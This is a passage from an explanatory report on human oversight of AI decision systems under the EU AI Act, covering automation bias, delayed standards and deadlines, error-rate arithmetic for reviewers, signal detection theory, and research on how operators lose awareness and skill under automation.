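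Even on their stricter reading, an authority would struggle to prove a breach from a single case. If the recruiter rejected a good applicant whom the software had ranked low, the cause may have been automation bias, or the recruiter may have read the CV carefully and misjudged it. Psychologists usually establish a bias from many decisions, often in experiments, and rerunning an employer's hiring round as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect authorities to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the conditions of review and check time stamps for signs of inattention. This looks more promising than trying to prove what the recruiter was thinking, because 300 decisions at twenty seconds each are evidence about the whole review process. But it depends on the records surviving, and the deployer may be free to delete its logs after six months.

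To judge whether a reviewer relied too much on an AI system, an authority may also have to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a provider treats its hiring software as fair if it selects every group at no less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. Ten women and ten men apply, and the software picks three women and four men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the list fails the provider's test. A reviewer might still judge the list fair. With groups this small, one more woman would have made the rates equal, and EU discrimination law depends more on context than on fixed ratios. If the reviewer approves the list, it is hard to tell whether they deferred to the software or correctly judged the list fair.

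Automation bias also affects which systems need oversight. A provider may decide for itself that a system in a listed field is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk of harm. One ground is that the system follows a completed human assessment and is not meant to replace or influence it "without proper human review". Software that comments on marks a teacher has already given might qualify, and would then be exempt from Article 14. Laux and Ruschemeier object that the teacher may still defer to the software, and that the exception sets no standard for the teacher's review. The Commission proposed to drop the requirement to register exempt systems in an EU database, but lawmakers kept it and only simplified the procedure, according to the law firm Cooley.

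A provider worried about fines could also make reviewers too distrustful of its software, for instance by attaching a doubtful note to every score. Suppose the software is right about nine in ten applicants, and a recruiter who is suspicious but no better informed overrides it in thirty cases, chosen almost at random. About 27 of those overrides would turn a right decision into a wrong one. These mistakes would hurt the employer and any applicants wrongly rejected, while the provider would have good evidence that it took automation bias seriously. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act may not address this kind of error because lawmakers chose to tolerate human mistakes as long as power does not shift to machines.

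Laux and Ruschemeier propose adding a "state of research" clause to the technical standards that accompany the Act. Providers, and ideally deployers, would have to keep up with research on how people work with AI, including the tendency to trust an algorithm too little. The most demanding version would require testing every oversight arrangement for automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies would impose such a costly requirement, and suggest a checklist verified by psychologists as an alternative. A checklist would at least force somebody to ask about workload, but it would measure the conditions of oversight, not how many errors reviewers catch.

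### Standards, guidelines and the new dates

The Act presumes that a system meets a requirement if it conforms to the corresponding harmonised standard, a technical standard that European bodies write at the Commission's request and the EU lists in its Official Journal. If a warning notice satisfies the standard on human oversight, it will usually satisfy the Act's oversight requirement too.

In August 2026, Germany's standards body, DIN, published its edition of a draft of that standard, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The draft treats testing for automation bias separately from awareness of it. It also covers reaction times, overload, situations where nobody could intervene in real time, and limits on the risk that can remain when a provider leaves oversight measures to the deployer. According to DIN, the public could comment until 7 October 2026.

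The clause on testing partly meets what Laux and Ruschemeier wanted. However, *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page on the draft by the British standards body BSI, describes the draft as intended primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The draft is therefore likely to do more to improve the software than the conditions in which an employer's staff use it. A provider that tests its interface on rested volunteers with ten applications each may learn little about how a recruiter with 300 would use it.

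The standards are late. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, and it covers quality management.

The Commission's guidance has also been slow. It released draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 after missing a February deadline, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) help companies work out whether a system is high-risk. In them, the Commission promises further guidelines on the requirements and on the duties of providers and deployers. Those will not be binding either, since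 only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Lawmakers responded to the delays by postponing the duties. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and cites the late standards as one of its reasons. It left the wording of Article 14 alone but changed when high-risk systems have to comply:

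- **2 December 2027** is the new date for stand-alone systems in the listed uses, such as hiring, credit and law enforcement. The original date was 2 August 2026.
- **2 August 2028** is the new date for AI that serves as a safety component in products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices and toys. The original date was 2 August 2027.

Articles 14 and 26 both follow this timetable, so the software company's and the employer's duties will begin on the same day. The Omnibus also weakened a training duty that already applied to providers and deployers of any AI system. They used to have to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate, and now they only have to take measures to support that literacy. Article 26 still contains the stricter requirement for "necessary" training, but recruiters will not benefit from it before December 2027.

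Some people may not benefit even then. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a stand-alone system already on the EU market before that date must meet the requirements only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Cooley adds that the exemption applies by type and model, so a provider can keep selling units of an old product if the design stays materially the same. The employer could therefore buy its ranking software in 2028 and still owe its applicants no oversight under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

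## What it means for oversight to work

The AI Act requires human oversight to be effective but does not set the share of errors a reviewer must catch. What share is enough depends partly on why lawmakers want a person involved. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) observe in *Humans in the Loop* that policymakers rarely explain this. The paper lists nine possible reasons for putting a person into an automated process. Five of them matter most for decisions about people: correcting errors, giving reasons, respecting dignity, bearing responsibility and slowing the process down.

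### What a reviewer is for

The most obvious purpose of oversight is to correct errors, and these include more than factual mistakes. Software that estimates the risk of a medical treatment may produce estimates that depend on the hospital being able to give blood transfusions. The estimates are right for most patients, but a doctor who knows that a patient is a Jehovah's Witness can adjust that patient's estimate. A reviewer may also correct for bias when the outputs fit the data but reproduce a prejudice in it.

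MIDAS, a system used by Michigan's unemployment agency, charged people with fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds without human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that an audit found 93% of these charges were wrong, compared with 44% when a person had reviewed the allegation. The reviewed cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not prove how much the reviewers helped. Even 44% is a terrible error rate for fraud allegations. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every fraud determination.

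The other four purposes have less to do with accuracy. A reviewer can give reasons, which help the person affected decide whether to accept the decision or contest it. Some people argue that a human decision better respects that person's dignity simply because a human made it. Crootof and colleagues find a weaker version more palatable, in which the reviewer has to do something for the person, such as listen to circumstances that the data leave out. A reviewer can also answer for the decision afterwards. Finally, because people are slow, a reviewer can slow a system down, as when a regulator requires human approval of individual trades to limit high-speed trading.

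### The case for a person who catches few errors

Suppose a judge consults COMPAS scores before sentencing and rarely notices when one is misleading. The defendant can still speak to someone who might change their mind, hears reasons that a higher court can examine, and knows who made the decision. Software that predicted reoffending slightly better would provide none of this, and someone facing ten years in prison might reasonably prefer the judge. This argument for keeping a human judge is strongest where no fact settles the right decision, as with the length of a sentence.

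There is some evidence that people care about this. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Martin and Waldman in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, although the source of the data mattered far more to them.

However, the defendant gets these benefits only if the judge considers the case. A recruiter who glances at a score for twenty seconds can give a rejected applicant no reason except the score, and would have to invent any fuller explanation afterwards. The recruiter does not seem to show the applicant any respect by glancing at the score. It would also be unfair to hold the recruiter responsible for a decision that they did not understand. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of human oversight that involved a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link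 between themselves and the crash.

The brake is a partial exception, because even a reviewer who reads nothing slows the process down. But the delay does little for the applicants unless somebody notices a problem during it.

The case for requiring a human reviewer therefore depends on the reviewer being attentive. Even an attentive reviewer may miss most errors because they are hard to see, but a legislature could still decide that it is worth giving people a hearing and reasons for the decision. Those benefits could not fully justify Article 14 of the AI Act, because the stated aim of oversight there is to prevent or minimise risks, which requires the reviewer to improve outcomes.

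### Better than the AI, or no worse than the person

Whether oversight counts as an improvement depends on what it is compared with. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) suggests that oversight may count as successful if the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person would without the AI.

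The two comparisons can give opposite results. Suppose a recruiter working alone makes the right decision about 80% of applicants, the software gets 90% right, and the recruiter using the software gets 85% right. The pair does better than the unaided recruiter but worse than the software. If a fault then cuts the software's accuracy to 50% and the pair's to 70%, the recruiter is correcting some of the software's errors but would make more correct decisions without it. Schlicker and colleagues found a similar pattern in an experiment where physicians classified heart sounds with an increasingly faulty AI. Physicians using the AI did worse than the AI alone while it worked well, and worse than unaided physicians once it stopped working well.

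Which comparison to use depends on what would happen otherwise. An agency that would otherwise decide by hand should ask whether its staff do worse with the software than without it. That requires knowing how they would have decided alone. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, reports that recent experiments usually record a participant's decision before and after the AI's advice for this reason. But if lawmakers permit a risky system *because* a person will catch its errors, decisions made with that person's oversight have to be better than the system's decisions alone.

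*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and describes three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. The person can take over when the system fails, detect and override its errors, or rely on it so selectively that the two together outperform either alone, which the paper calls synergy.

### Counting what the reviewer fixes and spoils

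For decisions with two options, such as approve or refuse, a little arithmetic shows when a reviewer improves on the system. Let *e* be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, *h* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and reverses, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly reverses. The reviewer fixes a share *e·h* of all cases and spoils a share (1 − *e*)·*f*. Accuracy therefore rises only if

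*e·h* > (1 − *e*)·*f*

If a system gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, a reviewer who catches 30% of the errors and wrongly reverses 5% of the correct outputs will fix 30 cases and spoil 45. Accuracy then falls from 90% to 88.5%.

This reviewer is six times as likely to reverse a wrong output as a correct one. They introduce more errors than they fix only because correct outputs outnumber wrong ones nine to one.

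If the system is wrong only 1% of the time, correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 99 to one, so the reviewer improves accuracy only if *h* is more than 99 times *f*. At the same rates as before, a reviewer checking 1,000 outputs would fix three and spoil about 50, and accuracy would fall from 99% to about 94%. To break even while catching 30% of the errors, they could wrongly reverse only three of the 990 correct outputs. Even a reviewer who caught every error would lower accuracy if they spoiled more than ten correct outputs.

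In practice, *h* probably gets worse as the system gets better. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, and cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which keeping supervisors vigilant costs more as the AI becomes more accurate. Applicants are still better off with the more accurate system, but its decisions are harder for anyone to improve on.

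At the other extreme, a reviewer needs no skill to improve on a system like MIDAS. If 930 of 1,000 fraud charges are false, a reviewer who decides each one by coin toss will drop about 465 false charges and 35 true ones. It would be odd to call this effective oversight, and lawmakers would do better to forbid such a system than to rely on reviewers to make it acceptable.

Most real reviewers perform better than a coin flip but less than perfectly. *EduPanel* (2026) tested an AI system that rates teaching videos. The researchers planted errors in some of its outputs and asked experts how far they agreed with each output. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. Suppose they had reversed every output they disagreed with, and every reversal of an error had corrected it. They would then have improved accuracy only if the system was wrong more than 18.5%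 of the time.

When a decision has more than two options, a reviewer can reject a wrong answer and replace it with another wrong one. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) shows this in language models that act as reviewers. A model that reviewed its own answers detected the most errors, but it also rejected 35% of the correct answers, and only 15% of its rejections led to a repair. A reviewer from a different model family detected fewer errors, but 43% of its rejections led to a repair, and only this reviewer raised accuracy significantly. We can't assume the percentages hold for people, but a person who catches many errors can fail to help for the same reasons.

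### Suspicion and skill

A reviewer can catch more errors by getting better at recognising them, or simply by rejecting more outputs. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, separates the two. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to reviewers, defining sensitivity as how well they can detect errors and response bias as how readily they report an error given the evidence they perceive.

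In a simple model of review, every output arouses some suspicion in the reviewer, who rejects those above a threshold. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but some look fine, and some correct ones look strange. If the reviewer lowers the threshold, they catch more errors but also reject more correct outputs. They can catch more errors without rejecting more correct outputs only if their sensitivity improves, meaning that the levels of suspicion aroused by wrong and correct outputs overlap less.

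The usual measure of sensitivity is *d′* = *Z*(*h*) − *Z*(*f*), where *Z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. For the reviewer who catches 30% of errors and spoils 5% of correct outputs, *d′* is about 1.12. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for wrong and correct outputs, the same skill with other thresholds gives these results for 1,000 cases and a system that is wrong 10% of the time:

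| Readiness to reject | Errors caught | Correct outputs reversed | Cases fixed | Cases spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11% | 1% | 11 | 9 | 90.2% |
| Medium | 30% | 5% | 30 | 45 | 88.5% |
| High | 61% | 20% | 61 | 180 | 78.1% |

A manager who told this reviewer to be more critical might be pleased to see the number of errors caught double, even as accuracy fell by ten percentage points. The reviewer does best by overriding the system only on strong evidence, and even with the ideal threshold they would add only about 0.3 percentage points to its accuracy. If the system were wrong 1% of the time, an equally skilled reviewer who cared only about accuracy should almost never override it, which to an observer would look the same as rubber-stamping.

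An AI's advice can also shift a person's threshold without making them better at the task. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some received recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. They needed less evidence than the others to say that the theme was present, but the groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy or sensitivity. People who knew more about the task had greater sensitivity, but their thresholds were no more stable. The participants were members of the public doing word puzzles, but if the same shift occurred among forensic analysts looking for a suspect, they would make more false accusations and miss fewer culprits, and anyone who checked only their accuracy would not notice.

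### When one mistake is worse than another

Mistakes in decisions about people rarely do equal harm, though the discussion so far has counted them equally. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives two examples in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). A bank that wrongly flags a payment as fraud annoys a customer, whereas a patient may die if a hospital misses their breast cancer. The EDPS suggests that reviewers' instructions might specify which kind of error to watch for.

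A reviewer can make decisions less accurate overall and still be well worth having, if the errors they correct are much more harmful than the ones they introduce. Suppose software refuses 1,000 requests for a benefit advance, 100 of them wrongly, and the reviewer catches 30% of the errors but also reverses 5% of the correct refusals. Thirty honest claimants and 45 fraudsters then get money, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 100 to 115. But if refusing an honest claimant does ten times as much harm as paying a fraudster, and paying a fraudster counts as one unit of harm, the reviewer has prevented 300 units and caused 45.

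The same reviewer might also check 1,000 requests that the software has approved, 100 of them fraudulent. At the same rates, the reviewer would stop 30 frauds and turn away 45 honest people, preventing 30 units of harm and causing 450. An agency that wanted to protect claimants would have this reviewer check refusals but not approvals.

The reviewer in this example reduces harm if leaving a wrong output uncorrected is more than 1.5 times as bad as making a correct one wrong. If the system is wrong only 1% of the time, the ratio has to exceed 16.5, so even the ten-to-one weighting would not justify reviewing refusals. Somebody has to choose the weights, and people will disagree about how many fraudulent payments are as bad as leaving one family without money for food. They should settle the weights before they see the results, because the right weights can make almost any reviewer who catches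 some errors look good.

Counting the errors caught may also undervalue reviewers because large errors are easier to spot. The experts in the *EduPanel* study caught 29% of planted errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. If the largest errors do the most harm, reviewers prevent a greater share of the harm than the share of errors they catch. But a small error can matter a great deal when it moves someone across a cut-off.

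### Why agreement rates mislead

Organisations often know little about their reviewers beyond how often they agree with the system. If a system is 99% accurate, a perfect reviewer agrees with it 99% of the time, while someone who approves everything unread agrees 100% of the time. An auditor who saw only these rates could easily fail to tell which reviewer was rubber-stamping.

Even when the system's accuracy is known, the reviewer's agreement rate doesn't determine how accurate the final decisions are. The reviewer who fixed 30 outputs and spoiled 45 overrode the system in 75 of 1,000 cases, so they agreed with it 92.5% of the time. With that same agreement rate, accuracy could have been anywhere from 82.5%, if every override had been a mistake, to 97.5%, if every override had been a correction. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022)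 makes the general point that the range of possible accuracies is widest when people follow the AI exactly as often as it is right.

Researchers sometimes say people rely too much on a system when they accept more of its suggestions than are correct. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists this test among several. But someone who accepted 90% of the suggestions from a 90% accurate system would pass it even if every override was a mistake and accuracy fell to 80%. Another test is whether people accept wrong suggestions more often than correct ones. This comes closer to measuring skill, but another reviewer of the same system could accept 70% of wrong suggestions and 95% of correct ones, and so pass while lowering accuracy.

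The EDPS is therefore right to treat as ambiguous one audit's finding that Spanish police followed a domestic violence risk tool in 95% of cases. To estimate *h* and *f*, an auditor needs to know the right answer in at least some cases, from a source other than the reviewer. DWP's figures on its fraud model have no such source.

### What a reviewer needs

An agency that knew *h* and *f* would know whether oversight works, but not how to repair it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the idea that the main aim of oversight is to reduce risk, and argue that a reviewer is effective if and only if they meet four conditions.

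Causal power means that the reviewer can change the system or its effects. A recruiter has an override button but no causal power if the employer ignores the overrides. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it. Self-control means being able to decide on an action and carry it out, which is difficult for someone who is exhausted or whose work is too monotonous to hold anyone's attention. Finally, reviewers need fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risks while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

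The conditions help identify why oversight failed. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave experts twenty minutes to check an AI's marks for two exercises with 41 answers each, or under fifteen seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They lacked the time to understand the answers, so more authority would not have helped them. Robodebt, Australia's automated scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, had a different problem. According to the EDPS, staff could in theory understand and override the debt notices, but management had told them to put volume before accuracy, so their intentions did not fit the role.

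A single measure can also help with one condition and harm another. Sterz and colleagues note that requiring reviewers to justify their decisions may make them pay closer attention, but may also lead them to let a wrong output stand if every override means writing a report.

Sterz and colleagues hold that someone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. If so, anyone who can oversee a system effectively can also fairly be held responsible for it. An organisation that appoints a reviewer without these three things gets neither effective error correction nor someone who can fairly be held responsible.

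Even with these conditions, the results of oversight still have to be measured. The reviewer who fixes 30 outputs and spoils 45 may have full authority, a clear head and good intentions but find the errors hard to spot. Sterz and colleagues could fairly reply that this reviewer lacks *sufficient* epistemic access, but nobody can tell whether access is sufficient without looking at the results. They leave "sufficient" vague on purpose, because different settings need different levels of knowledge, and they do not try to say how much effectiveness is enough.

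They also treat "meaningful" and "effective" oversight as synonyms, whereas the EDPS distinguishes them. It calls oversight meaningful when a person's active involvement improves the system's decisions and is more than a formality, and effective when that involvement has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. The definitions overlap, since better decisions are already a positive impact, but "meaningful" mostly describes the reviewer's part in the process, while "effective" describes the results.

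British debate has focused on the reviewer's role. In *Human rights in the loop*, Crick (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach their own view. Crick adds that they need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. A reviewer who read every file, thought independently and had the authority to change each decision would meet Crick's standard, and probably the ICO's, even if they corrected 30 wrong outputs and made 45 correct ones wrong. Under the AI Act's requirement of effective oversight, the same record should count as evidence of failure unless the 30 errors they corrected were considerably more harmful than the 45 they introduced.

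## Loss of awareness and skill when automation does the work

Studies of chemical plants and cockpits partly explain why capable reviewers miss errors. In both settings, engineers automated routine control decades before any law required human oversight of AI. The people who used to do the work stayed on to supervise the machines, and researchers found that many supervised them badly.

### The tasks nobody could automate

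The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic account of why operators lose awareness and skill under automation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She observed that designers often think of the human operator as unreliable and try to remove them from the system, but still leave them the tasks that the designers cannot work out how to automate. The operator therefore gets an arbitrary collection of jobs, chiefly watching the automatic control for faults and taking over when one appears.

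Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments to argue that even a highly motivated person can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm could monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Some managers make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge replies that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A recruiter can similarly click "reject" 300 times without noticing what they are rejecting.

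Taking over is even harder, because physical skills fade without use, and a formerly experienced operator who now only monitors may have become an inexperienced one. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting with a few small adjustments, and the output changes smoothly, while an inexperienced one overshoots in both directions. An operator who only monitors also lacks a current picture of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand might come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an emergency doesn't allow time for that. Takeovers also usually happen when something has gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

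Bainbridge also describes an irony that fits AI particularly well, in which an organisation installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear how the operator should know which to accept. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". That is too strong as a general claim, because someone who is worse than the software on average may still have information the software lacks, like the doctor who knows that a patient refuses blood transfusions. But it is true of a reviewer who sees only the data that the software has already used.

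### How supervision fails, step by step

Bainbridge's paper is a five-page argument that draws on other people's experiments. Later researchers tested parts of it, and their work suggests a sequence:

1. The person stops doing the task and only watches, so their attention drifts.
2. Their picture of the situation becomes incomplete or out of date.
3. When the automation fails, which is rare, they miss the failure or notice it late.
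4. They take over with skills that they have not used for a long time.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how well people notice when automation fails. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions in the aircraft's systems. The routine missed some malfunctions, and the researchers counted how many of these the participants caught. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between high and low every ten minutes.

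After about twenty minutes, participants monitoring an automated routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than those monitoring one with varying reliability. Some of the constant routines were unreliable, so it seems that people may stop checking a machine because it is predictable, even if it isn't very good.

When monitoring was their only task, however, the participants caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. This counts against the claim that people cannot monitor automation, at least for sessions of half an hour. The participants who did badly also had two manual tasks, and they understandably gave less attention to the task that a machine was already doing. People can also be distracted by their own thoughts, and *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme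 and Berberian, 2017) connects this ordinary tendency with failures of supervision.

Situation awareness means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes or recommends decisions in a specialist field. They compared several levels of control. From lowest to highest, the program only gave advice, needed the person's consent to act, acted unless the person vetoed it, or acted alone. Then the program failed, and the participants had to navigate for themselves.

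People with low situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. People stayed more aware when they kept more control over the task. Endsley and Kiris considered several causes for the loss of awareness, including lapses in vigilance and changes in feedback, and concluded that the most likely one was the shift from active to passive processing of information. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) cites their work for the more specific point that passive supervisors can still be aware of individual facts but understand less of what those facts mean together. For example, a benefits official who passively supervises an AI system might remember a claimant's rent and income without noticing that the rent is higher than the income.

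Slides on a NASA website divide the third step into two parts. A supervisor has to notice that something is wrong and then understand what it is. Automation can make noticing harder. For example, an autopilot that compensates for a failing engine keeps the aircraft steady, which hides the failure until the autopilot can no longer compensate.

### Better results until the automation fails

If people lose awareness when a machine does everything, one obvious remedy is to automate less. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" stands for degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the view that more automation improves performance while it works, but people cope worse when it fails. They call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall.

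The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions once by how much the machine did and again by how well people performed, treating differences that were not statistically significant as ties. They then calculated how closely the two rankings matched, from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (identical), and averaged the results across experiments.

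| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and the person took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The averages support the trade-off, but results vary a lot between experiments. Recovery was worse with more automation in five of the nine experiments that measured it, about the same in three, and better in one. Situation awareness fell with automation in five experiments and rose in two.

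One of the two was by Endsley and Kaber. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes the experiment, in which thirty students eliminated boxes moving across a screen, at ten levels of automation. In some trials the automation cut out three times, for a minute each. In others, the researchers froze the screen and asked the students what was happening. When the meta-analysis ranked the results, published in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), awareness tended to rise with the level of automation, and recovery from failures was almost unrelated to it. The expected loss of awareness did not reliably appear even in work by one of the researchers best known for studying it, though the ten-minute trials may have been too short for awareness to decay.

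The meta-analysis did find a stronger pattern in six experiments where the machine went from analysing information to choosing what to do. The correlation between that change and recovery was −0.90, but only two of the experiments measured recovery, so the figure deserves little weight. The proposed explanation, that people understand a situation better when they have to choose an action themselves, is more convincing. If that is right, DWP's fraud model leaves its reviewers in a fairly good position, because it selects which requests they see but does not recommend a decision. A tool that recommended refusal would leave them in a worse position.

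Researchers also disagree about whether the trade-off exists outside the laboratory. Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) had expert operators perform realistic control tasks in a full-scale simulator and did not find the trade-off. They doubt that results from simple tasks can predict how people will perform in complex systems. Wickens and colleagues accept that the study found no effect of automation but deny that it was a proper test. Designers of oversight can reasonably expect some loss of awareness as machines take over more of a task, but nobody can say how large it will be among experienced staff.

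### Skill that people stop using

Loss of skill is the slowest part of the process and the hardest to study. Bainbridge gives two reasons why this affects thinking as well as manual control. People retrieve knowledge more efficiently if they use it often, and they develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it worked. In 1983 former manual operators were monitoring many of the automated plants, and there was concern that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later operators would not have.

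A 2025 study of doctors who perform colonoscopies provides some recent evidence on AI. These doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, and software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that the share of colonoscopies done *without* AI in which the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI routinely. If routine AI use caused the whole decline, then in about six of every hundred patients the doctors missed adenomas they would previously have found.

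But the study compared the periods before and after the software arrived, and patients, workloads or referral practices may have changed in between. Sánchez calls the result a signal that needs further testing, and says such evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are. It is also unclear whether the doctors lost skill. They may have got used to waiting for the software to mark something and so searched less actively when it was off, in which case they might recover within days of noticing the habit.

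The decline in skill also has to be weighed against the improvement in detection from using the software. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes, the detection rate was 54.8% with AI and 40.4% without it. A patient whose doctor has working software is probably better off, even if the doctor has become somewhat worse at working alone. The lost skill matters if the software is unavailable, or if the doctor is supposed to find what it missed, as a law on human oversight requires.

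### From control rooms to case files

Most of the experiments involved a process that kept running while the person decided what to do. The oversight laws mostly concern people working from a case file, such as benefits officials, loan officers or recruiters. None of the experiments tested people reviewing decisions about other people, so applying the findings to these laws is an inference, and it is stronger for some findings than for others.

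The danger of having to take over in a split second mostly does not apply to office work. A recruiter can take another minute to realise that the software misread a job application, so slower decisions after a failure, the main harm that Endsley and Kiris measured, would do little damage in most offices. A recruiter also does not have to keep track of one process for hours. Each application is separate, so someone whose mind wandered during the last one can still read the next one properly.

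Reviewers have this advantage only if their employer gives them enough time. Bainbridge's operators took at least fifteen minutes to work out what their plant was doing, whereas the recruiter with 300 applicants spends twenty seconds on each.

Some legally required oversight resembles work in a control room. If software sends out rejections every evening unless a supervisor stops it, the supervisor may watch normal pass rates for months before anything goes wrong. The findings on monitoring apply more or less directly to this kind of oversight, known as human-on-the-loop. The EDPS considers that oversight may matter most while a person can still step in before an output takes effect, and stresses that the person needs enough time to react.

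Rare errors are a problem for both kinds of oversight, because a reviewer of an accurate system sees long runs of correct outputs. Parasuraman and colleagues' results suggest that the reviewer's other duties matter. An official who only checks decisions may stay more alert than one who also answers the telephone.

Errors are harder for the official to notice than for the plant operator. A fault in a plant usually produces a sign eventually, such as rising pressure, but a wrongly refused claim looks just like a rightly refused one and triggers no alarm. The EDPS warns against assuming that a system will pass unusual cases to a person, because systems often cannot detect when they have reached their limits.

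Someone reviewing a computer's decisions may also lack an independent picture of the case. Kaber and Endsley count accepting or rejecting a computer's actions as an out-of-the-loop role, alongside monitoring and supervising. Plant operators lose a picture they once had, but a reviewer who starts from a score or a summary may never form one. The reviewer could form one by reading the whole file first, but this adds work. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with the computer's help, because operators made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer as well. An organisation that bought software to save its staff from reading files is also unlikely to want to pay them to read every file.

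Reviewers probably lose skill too, but slowly, and the evidence for this is the thinnest. An official who spent ten years deciding claims by hand knows what an honest but badly completed form looks like. A successor who joins after the software is introduced may see only the claims it selects, and so have a poor idea of what an ordinary claim looks like. The endoscopists are the closest comparison, since they examine one patient at a time. However, many reviewers never had much feedback to learn from. With or without software, a recruiter does not find out how well rejected applicants would have done the job, and so may have less skill to lose than a pilot or a doctor.

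### Not knowing and trusting

Out-of-the-loop effects are easy to confuse with automation bias because both end with a person approving a wrong output, but they differ in what the person knew about the case. Suppose an official reads a benefit claim carefully, concludes that it is honest, then sees a high risk score and refuses it. This is automation bias, because the official understood the case and deferred to the score anyway. In an out-of-the-loop case, a second official thinks the software is useless but has fifty claims to clear before lunch, and refuses the same claim without taking in what it says.

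Automation bias and loss of situation awareness are often hard to separate in real cases, and researchers do not always distinguish them. The "complacency" in Parasuraman and colleagues' title involves both, since people who trust a machine watch it less and then know less about what it is doing. The 2014 meta-analysis counted following wrong advice as a sign of lost situation awareness, so its figure for awareness partly measures automation bias.

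The difference affects the choice of remedy, because neither hiding the risk score nor warning officials against trusting it would have helped the second official. An agency could find out which problem it has by adapting the method from Kaber and Endsley's experiment, interrupting reviewers in the middle of a case and asking what is in the file. Reviewers who cannot answer are out of the loop. If they can answer but still approve an output that the file contradicts, it is more likely that they trusted the machine over what they had read.

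## Deference to wrong outputs in experiments

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. People make an omission error when they miss a problem that the automated aid did not flag, and a commission error when they follow the aid's wrong advice.

### Missing what the aid misses and doing what it says

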